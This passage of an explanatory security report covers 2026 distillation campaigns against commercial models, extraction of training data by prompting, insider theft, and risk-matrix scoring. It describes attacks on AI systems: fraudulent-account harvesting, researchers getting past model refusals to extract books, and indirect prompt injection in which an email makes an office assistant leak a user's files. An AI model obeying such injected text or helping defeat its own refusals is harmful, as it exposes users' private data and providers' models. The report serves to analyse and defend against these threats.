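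Many providers responded by hiding the traces and showing customers a short summary. How much this protects a model depends on how much worse students do when trained on summaries instead of traces, which OpenAI tested in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The company trained students on programming and defensive security work, then gave them a light round of reinforcement learning. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He does not say how much better, which an assessor would need to know to decide what hiding the traces is worth. He also objects to the policy, because customers pay for those tokens and use them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

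Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reported a less reassuring result in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that researchers usually test a defence right after distillation, although a real copier would keep training the student. When they added reinforcement learning, students distilled from data easily available through current APIs improved as much as students given full hidden traces.

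Both findings can be true. Enough practice can make up for a poor start, and OpenAI's students had only a little. The two teams may also have measured different skills. Mathematics problems, for example, have clear right answers to practise against, unlike much security work. On this evidence, hiding traces makes copying harder for someone with little computing power, but probably does less against a well-funded laboratory that would run reinforcement learning anyway.

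### The teacher as judge

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, and the developer can also use the hosted model to score them. A simple program can score arithmetic, but an essay or a legal summary needs a judge, and a strong model can do that job. LawAI lists judging and verifying among the ways developers now use frontier models to improve weaker ones.

Suppose the student writes four answers to one question, and the teacher scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10. A common method compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

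$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

The average is 6, so the four values are 3, 0, −1 and −2. The training algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, each in proportion to its value, and leaves the second alone. After many thousands of questions, the student writes more of what the teacher rates highly.

When the teacher acts only as a judge, the student never trains on the teacher's text, and the teacher's reply may be only a digit or two. The score is useful even if the reasoning behind it is hidden. However, the student inherits the teacher's errors in scoring. If the teacher tends to give long answers higher marks, the student will learn to write needlessly long answers.

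Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such campaign, in which DeepSeek had the company's model, Claude, grade answers against set criteria. Claude was thus used as a reward model, the usual name for a scorer in reinforcement learning. Anthropic added that some laboratories also use a hosted model to write the training tasks, since a round of reinforcement learning can need tens of thousands of different ones. Searching a suspect's model for copied text would not detect either practice.

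### The campaigns of 2026

Until 2026, most public evidence of adversarial distillation came from academic experiments. In February of that year, the three leading American developers all reported adversarial distillation of their own models. Google described a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

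Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at programming and tool use. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million, spread across programming, data analysis, image understanding and computer use. DeepSeek had about 150,000, aimed at reasoning, grading and rewriting politically sensitive questions so that the answers would satisfy censors.

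Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. This is some of the best evidence that the outputs were valuable to MiniMax, because a customer with an ordinary product would have little reason to switch so much traffic so fast.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put the figure at more than 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. It also said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories in China, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns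 targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping dates, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

OpenAI's case from the same summer was much smaller and had a different aim. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to obtain the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, which began in the first days of July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation. The operators obtained some reasoning in readable form, but they did not break into a database or reach other customers' conversations.

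Set against the example firm's 1.5 million requests a day, the campaigns look like this:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Equivalent traffic at the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged by OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| Google's case | Over 100,000 | Not published | 1.6 hours |
| DeepSeek, on Claude | Over 150,000 | Not published | 2.4 hours |
| Moonshot, on Claude | Over 3.4 million | Thousands, over "hundreds" of accounts | 2.3 days |
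| MiniMax, on Claude | Over 13 million | Not published | 8.7 days |
| Alibaba, on Claude, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 1,150 | 19 days |
| Alibaba, on Claude, May to July | Over 151 million | About 860 on the peak day | 101 days |

The number of requests per account varies widely. In Alibaba's first reported campaign, the average account sent about 26 requests a day, fewer than the example firm's average customer. At the later peak, the average account sent 23 times as many as that customer. The users OpenAI flagged each sent two prompts a day. An assessor who expects a copier to use one very busy account will miss most of these cases. However, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods cut the amount of harvested data by roughly 90 to 99 per cent.

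### Who was behind them

A provider sees accounts, payment details and network addresses, and has to infer which company is behind them. Anthropic published more of its reasons for naming companies than others did. It said it traced details attached to the requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched such details to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic said it had high confidence but did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

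OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies list the models each company copied and often the skill it wanted. They say, for instance,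 that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is at least consistent with that claim.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. Later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names could account for some of the entries, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These inconsistencies don't disprove the campaigns,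 and the companies' separate reports support the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for conclusions about a particular model.

### How much copying contributes

There is now good evidence that several Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale, but little published evidence on how much their own models improved as a result.

NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, that distillation is the critical core of the six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. Anthropic made a somewhat weaker claim in February, when it wrote that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

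A large number of exchanges is good evidence of effort but not necessarily of benefit, since companies also spend heavily on things that turn out to help only a little. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small student models. Their importance depends on their content. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from a thousand examples, while grading data might have shaped a whole round of reinforcement learning or ended up in a discarded experiment. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could make up an entire fine-tuning set many times over. Both cases are called "distillation", but a single verdict on its importance is unlikely to fit them equally well.

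DeepSeek's published results also give some support to the other side. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on top of V3, without any worked examples to imitate, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. If this account is accurate, a laboratory with a strong base model and enough chips can develop reasoning by itself. But the result does not show what went into V3, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling data for that model too.

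The gap between Chinese and American models also cannot show whether the Chinese models depend on copying. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese models would lag if they depended on training on American models' answers, but also if their developers worked independently with fewer chips.

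Critics of the accusations point out that distillation is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a developer of the Olmo models at the American institute Ai2 writes that they are distilled from both open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come largely from Chinese models with public weights. Elon Musk, testifying in his case against OpenAI, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". If American developers do it too, distillation alone can hardly explain why one laboratory is ahead of another. The argument is weaker as a defence of the accused companies, because using a model with its owner's permission is different from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts.

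Replies from China have mostly been general denials. When a White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the 151 million exchanges.

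DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, when *Nature* published its work on R1. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which contain text written by other AI systems. Their statement covers only R1 and OpenAI, not the later campaigns against Claude.

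One could answer the question for a given model by training it twice, with and without the collected answers, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do this, and they have little reason to publish it.

A company assessing its own exposure is in a better position, because it can play the copier. The example firm could give a small team a public model, a fixed budget and ordinary customer access to its own API, and test the student on the work its customers pay for. Suppose the public model scores 50 per cent on that test, the firm's model 80 per cent and the student 74 per cent. The student has then closed

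$$\frac{74-50}{80-50}=80\%$$

of the gap. If the team needed 20,000 answers to get there, the firm would know that about 19 minutes of its total traffic carries most of its advantage on that task. A result near zero would suggest that its advantage is in something the answers don't convey, such as private data that the product looks up for each customer.

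## How insider theft of data differs from an outside attack

Distillation uses answers that the provider deliberately sends out, whereas training data and other customers' conversations should never leave the company. To reach that data, an outsider can break in, go through a supplier, or try to get the model to output some of it, but an insider may already be able to open the files.

### Outside routes to training data

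Suppose the example firm's training data include 50,000 worked examples, each about 1,000 tokens long, that it paid accountants and lawyers to write. At roughly four bytes per token, the set takes up 200 MB, about as much as a short video.

An intruder who steals a password or exploits a software flaw usually gets into some ordinary machine. To steal these examples, the intruder must still find where the firm keeps its training data, obtain the permissions of someone who may read it, copy the files and send them out. Any of these steps can fail or set off an alarm, and the search may take a long time because the folder names mean nothing to an outsider. Sending the files out is much easier than sending out model weights, however. The examples take up about 200 MB, compared with 140 GB for the firm's model, so the transfer would hardly stand out.

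A supplier may be an easier target than the firm itself. The company that recruited the accountants and lawyers probably kept copies of their work, and its security may be worse. Attackers can also use a supplier to weaken the firm's own defences. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, give the example of an AI system that watches a network for intruders. Someone who poisoned its training data could make it ignore any traffic that carries a hidden trigger. They consider it impractical for a single organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it relies on. Their programme studied sabotage, but a thief could use the same method to avoid detection.

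### What a model reveals from memory

An attacker can extract training data without breaking in, just by sending prompts. This works when the model has memorised a passage, meaning it gives a very high probability to that exact sequence of tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that researchers usually test for this with 100 tokens of known training text. They give the model the first 50 and count the passage as extracted if it produces the other 50.

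Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $t$, when everything before it is also correct. If the server samples from these probabilities, the chance of getting the whole continuation in one attempt is

$$P=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p_t$$

and the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-P)^n$.

If every correct token has a probability of 0.99, $P$ is about 0.61, and the attacker will probably succeed at the first or second attempt. At 0.9 per token, $P$ falls to about 0.005, and the attacker needs about 580 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. At 0.5 per token, $P$ is about one in a quadrillion. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker recover text that the model has nearly memorised, but not text that is merely a plausible output.

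The test works only if the tester already has the passage. A thief who wants the example firm's worked examples has neither the first 50 tokens to send nor the other 50 to compare with the output. If the model produces a convincing example about sales tax, the thief can't easily tell whether a lawyer wrote it or the model made it up.

Even people who have the text can misread the result. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat a passage from the user's prompt whether or not it trained on that passage. A test run only on training data would count this repetition as memorisation. Running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have trained on corrects for this. The example firm could get such text by keeping some of its lawyers' examples out of training. If the model completed 12 of 1,000 training examples exactly, but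 also 2 of 1,000 held-out ones, memorisation would explain roughly 10 of the 12.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early experiments recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive, from models that the researchers could only query. Later work found that models memorise more when they are larger and when their training data contains more repetition. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extended this to a commercial product, using about $200 in queries to get early versions of ChatGPT to produce more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data word for word, including some people's contact details. They could not choose the passages, and they confirmed them by searching a very large collection of public web text. Nobody outside the example firm could check its private examples that way.

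Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after particular texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover whole books from four commercial models, starting from each book's opening words. Their measure counts only long stretches that match the book almost exactly. One run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

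| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it refused to continue after the first chapter |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so their results do not rank the models. They also chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less of the book. They told the four providers in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since had successors, whose safeguards may be better or worse.

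For a company worried about its own data, the Harry Potter figures are close to a worst case, because the internet contains many copies and quotations of that book. The example firm's expert examples exist in one place, so the model is less likely to have memorised them. However, the firm may have trained on them several times, which would make memorisation more likely, and short unusual strings such as phone numbers are a known exception. The firm can measure memorisation directly because, unlike the thief, it has the original text.

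### The same data in an insider's hands

An employee who prepares training data already has permission to read the 50,000 examples, and knows which folder holds them and which of several versions is the good one. Copying all 200 MB over a 100-megabit-per-second office connection takes 16 seconds.

An outsider would need at least 50,000 requests to extract all 50,000 examples through prompts, even if the model had memorised every example and output one per request. At the pace of the firm's average customer, this would take more than three and a half years. The insider can also take only the 5,000 examples on tax, together with the notes on how reviewers graded them.

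Even staff used to need time to learn where a company kept its data. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. At any company that gives its staff an AI search tool, a new employee can ask it where something is and get an answer that a colleague might have hesitated to give.

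An insider with time can also take data in small amounts. The best-documented case from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of stealing trade secrets against him, and prosecutors accused him of secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. They said he had moved more than 500 files from Google's network to a personal account over about a year, or roughly two per working day. An engineer may open far more files than that in an ordinary morning. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

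Ding's files were about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, not the training data. But someone who can copy two design documents a day could just as easily copy two files of expert examples.

### Customer conversations

Prompting the model is much less useful for stealing customer conversations. They are stored in a database, and the model's weights contain nothing from them unless the provider has trained on them. An outsider therefore has to reach the database, steal a customer's key, or attack something connected to the data.

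An outside attacker can also steal data through a supplier, but only the data that supplier holds. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which it used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The attacker exported names, email addresses and similar details of API customers, but no prompts or answers, because Mixpanel had none.

Hostile text is a danger more specific to language-model products, because a model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest of its input. If an assistant can read a user's private files and also send information elsewhere, a stranger may be able to write an email that causes the assistant to send out some of what is in those files. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office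 assistant, which could have leaked a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

An attacker who uses hostile text to manipulate a user's assistant can get only what that assistant can read, and depends on the assistant to find it. The theft looks like authorised work in the access records because the assistant uses the permissions the user gave it. It is still an outside attack, since the person behind it has no authorised access.

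Any of the example firm's 12 log readers can do the same job by searching for a customer's name, which brings up that customer's exchanges from the past 30 days. After that, copying about 37 new exchanges a day is enough to keep up with an average account, and this would not show up in any measure of the firm's total traffic.

There is little public evidence of staff at AI companies selling customers' conversations. The clearest cases come from other industries, where support staff have similar access. In one, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, Twitter employees Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah gave Saudi officials private information about users. The officials wanted information about particular people, including dissidents and critics of their government. In August 2022 a jury found Abouammo, who had taken payments from a Saudi official, guilty of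 acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges. Alzabarah had already left the United States.

In the second, larger case, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. It reported 69,461 affected customers to the state of Maine. The records included names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but no passwords. The criminals wanted to use them to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay.

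Coinbase said its monitoring had caught some of these people opening records without a business reason in the preceding months, and that it had dismissed them. It apparently did not realize the incidents were part of one campaign until the demand arrived. An AI company could make the same mistake, because each of several bribed workers may seem to be acting alone, out of curiosity.

### What each thief gets and leaves behind

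The table compares an insider with two kinds of outsider, because breaking into a company's systems has little in common with prompting its model.

| | Outsider who prompts the model | Outsider who breaks in | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | An ordinary customer account | None, until a flaw, a stolen password or a supplier provides some | Valid credentials, often with a good reason to open the data |
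| Speed | Slow, within the account's rate limit | Possibly weeks to get in and find the data, then as fast as the network allows | Seconds or minutes, or months if the insider takes a little at a time |
| Completeness | Fragments, mostly of text that appears in many places | Whole files, if the intruder finds the right ones | Whole files of the insider's choice |
| Traces left | Every prompt and answer, in the provider's own logs | Odd logins, unfamiliar software, unusual transfers | Access records that look like work, under the insider's own name |
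| Motive | A rival's curiosity, research, evidence for a lawsuit | Extortion, resale, espionage | Money, the next job, a grievance, pressure from outside |
| Legal remedy | Closing the account, suing for breach of terms | Prosecution for computer crime, if police can find and reach the intruder | Dismissal, a civil claim, prosecution of a known person |

An intruder does things that no employee would normally do, so a company may notice the attack early but struggle to learn who did it. An insider's name is in the records from the start, but the theft is harder to recognize, and the company may not investigate until the data turn up somewhere else.

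Knowing who took the data helps in court, though less than one might expect. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use that database. An employee who takes conversations they are allowed to read for work may have the same defence. Prosecutors therefore tend to use other laws, such as trade-secret law in Ding's case and foreign-agent law in the Twitter case. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that let all 400 staff read its training data would have a weaker claim against an employee who took it.

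Someone who extracts training data through prompts may have violated only the terms of service. If the text belongs to somebody else, the provider can face the greater legal risk. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text in a model and its reproduction in answers can both infringe copyright. In two American cases, the judges found that training can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. Publishers and authors therefore have a good reason to attempt extraction themselves.

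If customer conversations are stolen, the company's duties depend little on who took them. Privacy laws and contracts may require it to inform regulators and customers whether the thief was an insider or an outside attacker.

### How people become insiders

Ding was already a trusted employee when he began to copy files for use elsewhere. In the Coinbase case, outsiders sought out people with access and offered them money. Other insiders act under threat, or take the job to steal. A company can screen applicants for that intent, but a background check at hiring can't predict whether an employee will later be offered a bribe.

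The most recent case at an AI developer is so far only an accusation. On 9 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company staff had found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering to check on the device.

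The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not stealing data. On the day prosecutors announced it, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). Both statements can be true, since a company has many confidential files outside those three categories, but the later one makes the case look more like ordinary insider theft.

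It is disputed who, if anyone, he was working for. AsiaOne reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The judge who released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November was unconvinced, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and they planned to argue for this at a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

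If the allegations are true, the case also shows how an insider can use ordinary access to go beyond what he is authorized to do. Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room, but his job got him into the building and let him use the company's search tools. According to the complaint, he used one of these tools to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. A recorder in such a room picks up know-how that may not exist in any file, and controls on file transfers would not stop someone from stealing it this way.

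Anthropic has described the risk of planted employees at its own company. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and people backed by foreign states could put pressure on staff after they join, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the statement about applicants describes something that had already happened. The passage does not give the number of applicants or indicate whether any were hired.

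Experts outside the companies also take the problem seriously. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas for joint work by government and industry.

### Borderline cases

An insider is someone who misuses authorised access or lets it be misused. Ding clearly fits this definition, but many incidents are harder to classify, and two assessors who classify them differently will get different totals for the same company.

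If a contractor at an outside support company accepts $5,000 to export one customer's conversations, that is insider theft, because the example firm authorised the access that the contractor misused. This is true even if the contractor has never met anyone at the firm and an outsider planned and paid for the theft. The firm therefore has to include other companies' staff when it counts potential insiders. If 30 people at the support company can read the firm's logs in addition to its own 12, 42 people are in a position to sell them.

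Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password through a flaw in her laptop's software. This is an intrusion, because the thief has no authorised access and the engineer has neither misused hers nor let anyone else do so. If she had sold the password, it would be insider theft, though the access records might look identical. Her name will appear in the records in either case, so an investigator who treats every named record as proof may accuse the wrong person. The thief can also open everything the engineer can, so limiting her access reduces the damage from both intrusion and insider theft.

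Carelessness is harder to classify, because "lets it be misused" could cover almost any mistake. A workable test is whether the person knowingly broke the terms on which the firm gave them access. An employee who wants to work at home shares a folder of customer conversations through a public link, knowing that the rules forbid it, and a stranger downloads it. He took nothing for himself, but he knowingly removed the protection, so it is reasonable to treat him as an insider. If nobody finds the link, the firm has had an exposure but no theft. An employee who types her password into a convincing copy of the firm's login page has broken no rule that she knew of, and calling her an insider would put a large share of ordinary intrusions in the wrong category.

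## Rating how likely and how costly each threat is

Risk assessments usually rate how likely a threat is and how much harm it would do, then combine the two ratings into a priority. Model extraction and insider data theft are usually rated "low likelihood, high impact". That could describe a theft that happens once in 20 years or once in 2,000, and the loss of one quarter's profit or of the whole company. An assessor can test the rating only by giving numbers for likelihood and impact, even rough ones.

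### How a risk matrix produces the label

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other, and a priority in each cell. National and international standards encouraged many organisations to adopt such tables, Cox (2008) writes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, although little research had checked whether they improve decisions. The example firm's matrix might look like this:

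| Likelihood in a year | Impact under $1 million | Impact of $1 million to $5 million | Impact over $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | Medium | High | High |
| 5% to 25% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 5% | Low | Low | Medium |

Nobody at the firm remembers a theft of weights, so its security team rates the likelihood as low, which is the bottom row of the matrix. Everyone can imagine a rival selling the stolen model, so the team rates the impact as high, which is the right-hand column. It puts an insider leak of customer data in the same cell for the same reasons. Copying through the API seems more likely but less harmful, so the team puts it in the middle row on the left and gives it a low priority. Because the team judges likelihood by what it remembers and impact by what it can imagine, it will nearly always rate a rare and frightening threat as "low likelihood, high impact".

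Suppose the team then writes down the figures it had in mind. It estimates a 20 per cent chance per year of copying by query, at $0.5 million each time; a 2 per cent chance of an insider leak of customer data, at $10 million; and a 0.5 per cent chance of theft of the weights, at $20 million. Multiplying each chance by its cost gives the expected loss, which is the average cost per year over a very long period. The expected loss is $100,000 for copying by query, $200,000 for the insider leak and $100,000 for theft of the weights.

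### Cox's objections and a reply

According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that a single cell can hold very different risks. In the firm's matrix, a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $6 million and a 4 per cent chance of losing $100 million both get a medium priority, but the first has an expected loss of $600 and the second has an expected loss of $4 million.

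A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. If copying cost the firm $0.9 million instead of $0.5 million, its expected loss would rise to $180,000, but copying would still have a low priority. Theft of the weights would have a medium priority, even though its expected loss is only $100,000.

This problem is worst when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe, as security threats often are. Cox warns that matrices can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and split each scale into two bands at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 falls below both splits, so it gets a low priority. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 is above one split, so it gets a medium priority. But the first has an expected loss of 0.14 and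 the second only 0.09. If the likelihood and impact of every risk on the list add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in plain language why a matrix ranks risks in the same order as a numerical ranking only under certain conditions. The bottom row of the firm's matrix, which holds the rarest threats, includes likelihoods close to zero. Every cell in that row therefore contains some risks with a negligible expected loss, however severe their impact, so none of the cells can reliably be given top priority. An assessor who places theft of the weights in that row but thinks it deserves top priority has to make the case separately.

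Cox also argues that companies cannot allocate money well using these categories. The firm's matrix gives an insider leak and theft of the weights the same priority, but halving the chance of a leak would save $100,000 a year on average, compared with $50,000 for theft. The categories are also subjective, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, for example if one pictures a typical leak and the other pictures the worst leak imaginable.

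A defender of matrices can reply that a rough ranking is sometimes all the data allow. The firm's 0.5 per cent is a guess, and the decimal point makes it look like a measurement. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that matrices help a workshop reach timely results. He accepts most of the findings against matrices but objects that the critics study poorly defined ones, in isolation from the information people put into them.

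*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions to express uncertainty. This seems right for the threats considered here. An assessor who can't defend an estimate of 0.5 per cent can still write "between 0.05 and 5 per cent", which is more informative than "low" and easier for a colleague to challenge. A matrix is still useful for quickly sorting a long list of threats, as long as it shows its numerical bands and someone rechecks every threat rated rare but severe.

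### Thefts and leaks of weights

The evidence that weight theft is unlikely is mostly the lack of known cases, which is weak evidence that the defences work. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also reported that security varies across the industry and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

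Several incidents in 2026 came close to weight theft, but none is a clear case of it. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. The code belonged to the software around the model.

In April, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. They belonged to an online forum, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group located the model using that member's credentials and details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Using a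 hosted model is very different from holding its weights, because a provider can cut off a user's access but can't recall a copied file. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) blurs this distinction by calling the incident a leak in its headline.

The known leaks of weights began with people who had received the file legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model appeared on a public website. Mistral, the French company that had trained it, said an employee of an early-access customer was responsible. RAND's count of one irreversible leak and arguably a second refers to these two cases.

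A count of thefts can leave out these files because nobody had to break in to obtain them. But whoever passed them on misused authorised access, as an insider does. The public record therefore contains no confirmed thefts by intruders and at least two leaks by authorised recipients. The example firm does not share its weights with any other organisation, so the leaks are weak evidence of its present risk. They would become highly relevant if the firm started installing the model on customers' premises.

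The leaks also provide some evidence about cost. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor less than five months after the LLaMA leak, so the leak had probably not destroyed much commercial value. Mistral described its leaked model as an old one. A company that depends on selling access to its best current model would lose far more. *CloakLM* points out that for many providers the model is the entire product.

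### How much an absence of thefts can prove

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. They have a standard method for estimating how high the risk could still be, called the rule of three, which also works for thefts.

A company-year is one company observed for one year, so six developers observed for five years make 30 company-years. Suppose that thefts happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per company per year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ company-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with an empty record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

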